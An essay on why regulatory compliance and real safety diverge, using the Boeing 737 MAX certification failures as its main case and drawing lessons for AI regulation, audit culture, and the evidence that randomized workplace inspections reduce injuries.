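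The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth derivative of that aircraft. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, roughly the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

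The crew was the safeguard, and federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots.

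In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds and didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if something failed. Hours after approving this redesign, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. As a result of the removal, most pilots didn't know the software existed. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

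The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to authorised representatives, Boeing employees who check compliance on its behalf. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty readings. Colleagues discounted these concerns, and the representative didn't pass them on to the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure".

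Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely. The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft on Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after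 take-off, killing 157 people.

Both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, and they faced a malfunction that Boeing's test pilot had struggled with in a simulator. Some critics still blamed the pilots, as well as the airlines' maintenance, which did have faults.

In February 2019, between the crashes, a draft FAA review found that Boeing had not breached any regulations in its work on MCAS. A report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that two crashes of a "compliant airplane" in less than five months showed that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The FAA (2022) itself later listed three features of MCAS as safety issues: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands, and how far it could move the stabiliser.

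### Was the aircraft really compliant?

One objection is that Boeing got its approval partly by deception, so the crashes show what happens when a company cheats rather than when it complies. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, filed in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements. The group therefore used incomplete and inaccurate information to decide what training pilots needed.

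There are other reasons to doubt that the aircraft complied. The approved design included an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. The alert didn't work on more than 80% of the fleet, so those aircraft didn't conform to the design. An international panel of regulators also said Boeing's fragmented documentation made it hard to tell whether the company had fully demonstrated compliance.

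No jury has decided the fraud charge against Boeing. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), prosecutors said in 2024 that the company had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate fraud-prevention programme, but they dropped the case in 2025 on condition that Boeing pay $1.1 billion in fines and take remedial action. The court left the dismissal in place in March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). In 2022, a jury had acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot of deceiving the FAA group, according to an update to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*.

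Part of the committee's conclusion still holds despite the objection. The deception concerned training, and other Boeing employees told the FAA staff who judged airworthiness about the expanded role of MCAS, according to the Department of Justice agreement. The aircraft still received its certificate. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

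Boeing had no legal duty to report the ten-second test. The faulty alert did breach the approved design, but the FAA's acting head told the committee that the aircraft didn't need the alert to meet safety regulations.

The 737 MAX is therefore weak evidence that an entirely honest company can follow every rule and build a deadly aircraft, but much stronger evidence that a regulator can follow its own process, find no breach in a design, and certify an unsafe one.

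### Why compliance and safety come apart

Several things went wrong with the 737 MAX at once, but any of them can cause harm separately, including in AI systems.

Compliance checks often measure a stand-in for harm, because harm is hard to observe before launch. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot might have to display a warning below every answer about doses. An inspector can easily check for the warning, but the chatbot can pass and still tell a parent to give a toddler the adult dose. The impact ratio in New York City's hiring law is also a stand-in, because it compares how often groups advance but doesn't show whether a hiring tool picks people who can do the job.

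Technology can also move faster than the rules. The inspector general found that the FAA's guidance didn't adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models. Modern systems for displaying faults had been common in newly certified aircraft since 1982, but the FAA exempted the 737 MAX from having one after Boeing argued that it would be impractical and expensive. Such exemptions save companies from redesigning a product whenever standards improve, but they leave passengers with older protections. AI rules have similar gaps. For example, the US guidance on bank models leaves out AI agents.

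An approval can rest on a false assumption. Boeing told the committee that it had relied on "well-accepted, industry-wide assumptions" about pilots, but these assumptions proved inaccurate. A reviewer who checked only Boeing's calculations could have found them all correct. The Nimrod safety case also described a compartment as having fire protection that it lacked. AI deployments often rely on the assumption that people will catch the system's errors, but people may check less carefully as they come to trust it.

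Parts that each pass inspection can interact badly. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports an international panel's finding that the documents Boeing submitted to the FAA didn't evaluate MCAS, the anti-stall system, as "a complete and integrated function". The head of the FAA later told Congress that certification needed to move away from an item-by-item approach and consider how all the systems and the crew interact. A bank could have the same problem if one AI system wrongly blocked a customer's rent payment as possible fraud and another lowered her credit limit because of the missed payment. Each system may work as approved, but the customer loses credit because of the bank's mistake.

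The system or its use may change after the assessment. Boeing's failure analysis predated the redesign that gave MCAS more power. The attack on LiteLLM took only days, so an audit report on an earlier period couldn't have covered it. An employer might buy software to sort applications for warehouse jobs and later use the same scores to decide whom to lay off, although nobody has tested whether those scores predict how well current staff work.

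A compliant system can cause harm that the rules don't cover. A delivery company's routing software could comply with every limit on speed and drivers' hours, yet send 400 vans a day past one primary school. California's law on frontier AI doesn't cover deaths that happen one at a time because of bad medical advice. Every law needs a limited scope so that companies know what to check. The danger is that a company assumes it is responsible only for the harms the law covers.

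Finally, an organisation can make meeting the measure its aim, rather than safety. At Boeing, avoiding simulator training was a "design objective" for the 737 MAX. In June 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed. The description could make approval easier, but it did not help pilots respond if the aircraft went into a dive.

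In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, which gives organisations a reason to reshape themselves into something easy to audit. He warned that the values of auditing can then come to guide the work itself. For example, a benefits office might judge its chatbot by the share of enquiries that never reach a member of staff. If 1,000 people enquire, and the chatbot helps 600, 300 give up and 100 reach a member of staff, the score is 90%. If the office hides the button for reaching staff and 50 more people give up, the score rises to 95%, although the office has helped 50 fewer people.

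### When paperwork replaces safety

Power also described the opposite failure, in which an organisation keeps its audit files separate from its real work, so the files satisfy auditors but change little else. Producing them still takes staff time. A safety team of five people, each working 40 hours a week, has 200 hours a week in total. If a new reporting rule takes 60 of those hours and the company hires nobody, the team has 30% less time to test the system or talk to the people who use it.

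*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes safety work from the safety of work. Safety work is activity meant to manage safety, such as meetings, risk assessments, audits and training records, while the safety of work is the prevention of injury. Rae and Provan argue that evidence of safety work takes the place of evidence that people are safer, because the latter is extremely difficult to obtain. For example, it is much easier for a company to show that all its staff took a course on overseeing AI than to show that they now catch more of the AI's errors.

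Observation of safety professionals gives this argument some support. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative and social tasks and on demonstrating safety to others. Physical safety work, such as changing equipment, was harder for them to do within their organisations. They often couldn't state an objective for their tasks, and managers' other goals took priority over their advice. An ethnography can't show how many injuries they would have prevented by spending their time differently.

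Regulators may be partly responsible for the problem. *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a session with Provan and Rae for the Australian workplace regulator Comcare, asked what evidence supports regulating management systems to make frontline work safer indirectly. The same question applies to AI rules that require policies, procedures and impact assessments without setting a limit on harm.

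But some paperwork is useful. Rae and Provan say that safety work may be necessary even where it doesn't prevent injuries, because organisations have to convince others that they are doing enough before they can operate. A record can also prevent harm directly. After the Lion Air flight on 28 October, the captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention that the crew had cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The next day's crew therefore lacked information that could have helped them identify the problem and might have saved the 189 people who died.

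A safety team could ask who will act differently after reading each document. For the maintenance log, that was obviously the next crew. If nobody can name such a reader for a 60-page impact assessment, the team could try to shorten it and spend the time saved on testing.

### Evidence that enforcement reduces harm

Rules can also reduce harm, and some of the best evidence comes from workplace inspections. The effect of inspections is usually hard to measure because inspectors tend to go where accidents have happened. A factory that averages ten injuries a year might have 18 in an unlucky year, get a visit, and return to ten the next. Injuries would fall by 44% even if the inspection had no effect.

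California avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that inspectors could have visited but didn't. Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, according to a summary in *OSHA Inspections* (Blanding, 2012).

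Levine (2012) told Congress that inspected firms also had 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, which covers injured employees. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. This doesn't prove there was none, but it is evidence against the claim that inspections seriously harmed these businesses.

After inspections, compensation costs appear to have fallen by a larger percentage than the number of reported injuries. An inspection could reduce reported injuries by making managers discourage reports, but if workers had merely stopped reporting cuts and bruises, costs would have fallen by a smaller percentage than injuries.

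The same researchers later studied a federal programme aimed at the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, where injury rates were two to four times the national average. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes this as a large, multi-site trial. In results published in 2023, each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of about 9%. The two studies aren't fully independent because the same team ran both, but the second covered a different programme and found an effect of similar size.

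In the California study, both groups of workplaces had to follow the same safety laws, so the comparison measures the benefit of an inspection, not of the laws themselves. It suggests that a rule achieves more when somebody visits to check, which is a reason to doubt rules that rely on companies to assess themselves.

The result may not fully apply to AI, because an inspector can see that a saw has no guard but may see nothing wrong with hiring software. An AI inspection would probably have to include tests on real cases, since reading the company's policies wouldn't be enough. Regulators could measure whether such inspections work by choosing some companies to inspect at random, as California did.

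### When compliance is a floor

People often call compliance a floor, meaning that the rules guarantee a minimum level of safety and an organisation can add more. This is true of a rule that requires a guard on a circular saw. The guard prevents a known injury, an inspector can see it, and the workshop can still train its staff to work more safely. In general, the claim holds when the required measure reduces the risk where people use the system, somebody enforces the rule, and the rule doesn't discourage better protection.

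Many AI rules, including those in the EU AI Act, require certain procedures but don't limit the error rate, so following them doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety.

A rule can also discourage safety improvements. In 2013, a Boeing engineer suggested giving the 737 MAX a computer-based speed indicator that could be compared with the measured speed, as on Boeing's 787. According to the House committee, managers rejected the idea because of its cost and because it could have led to required simulator training, which Boeing wanted to avoid. The FAA had good reason to require more training for bigger changes, but combined with Boeing's commercial promises, that requirement gave managers a reason to leave out a safety feature. Nobody can be sure that the feature would have prevented either crash.

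A well-meant rule can also cause harm by delaying a fix. Suppose a fault in hospital software kills two patients a month, and the hospitals can't easily switch the software off. The company has a fix, but the rules require a three-month assessment before any update, so six more patients die. The assessment also prevents deaths by stopping bad updates. If one update in 20 would kill 40 people before anyone noticed, stopping every bad one prevents an average of two deaths per update. Delaying a fix like this one then causes four more deaths than it prevents, on average. If a bad update would kill 200 people, the assessment prevents an average of ten deaths, more than the six caused by the delay. A faster route for urgent fixes, with a short test on past prescriptions and a way to restore the old version, could prevent many of the deaths in both cases.

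A minimum requirement can also lead companies that exceed it to test less. Suppose a company voluntarily tests its system on 3,000 emergencies, and a new standard then requires 1,000. A manager who wants to cut costs can propose the smaller test and call it compliant. If neither test finds a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. The same standard improves testing at companies that used to try only 50 cases, so its overall effect depends on how many companies test more because of it and how many test less.

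Legislators can limit harm from compliant systems by adding a general duty to reduce risk, so that meeting the specific rules isn't always enough. British employers, for example, must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Article 82 of the EU AI Act is a weaker safeguard, because authorities can use it only after somebody has noticed the danger.
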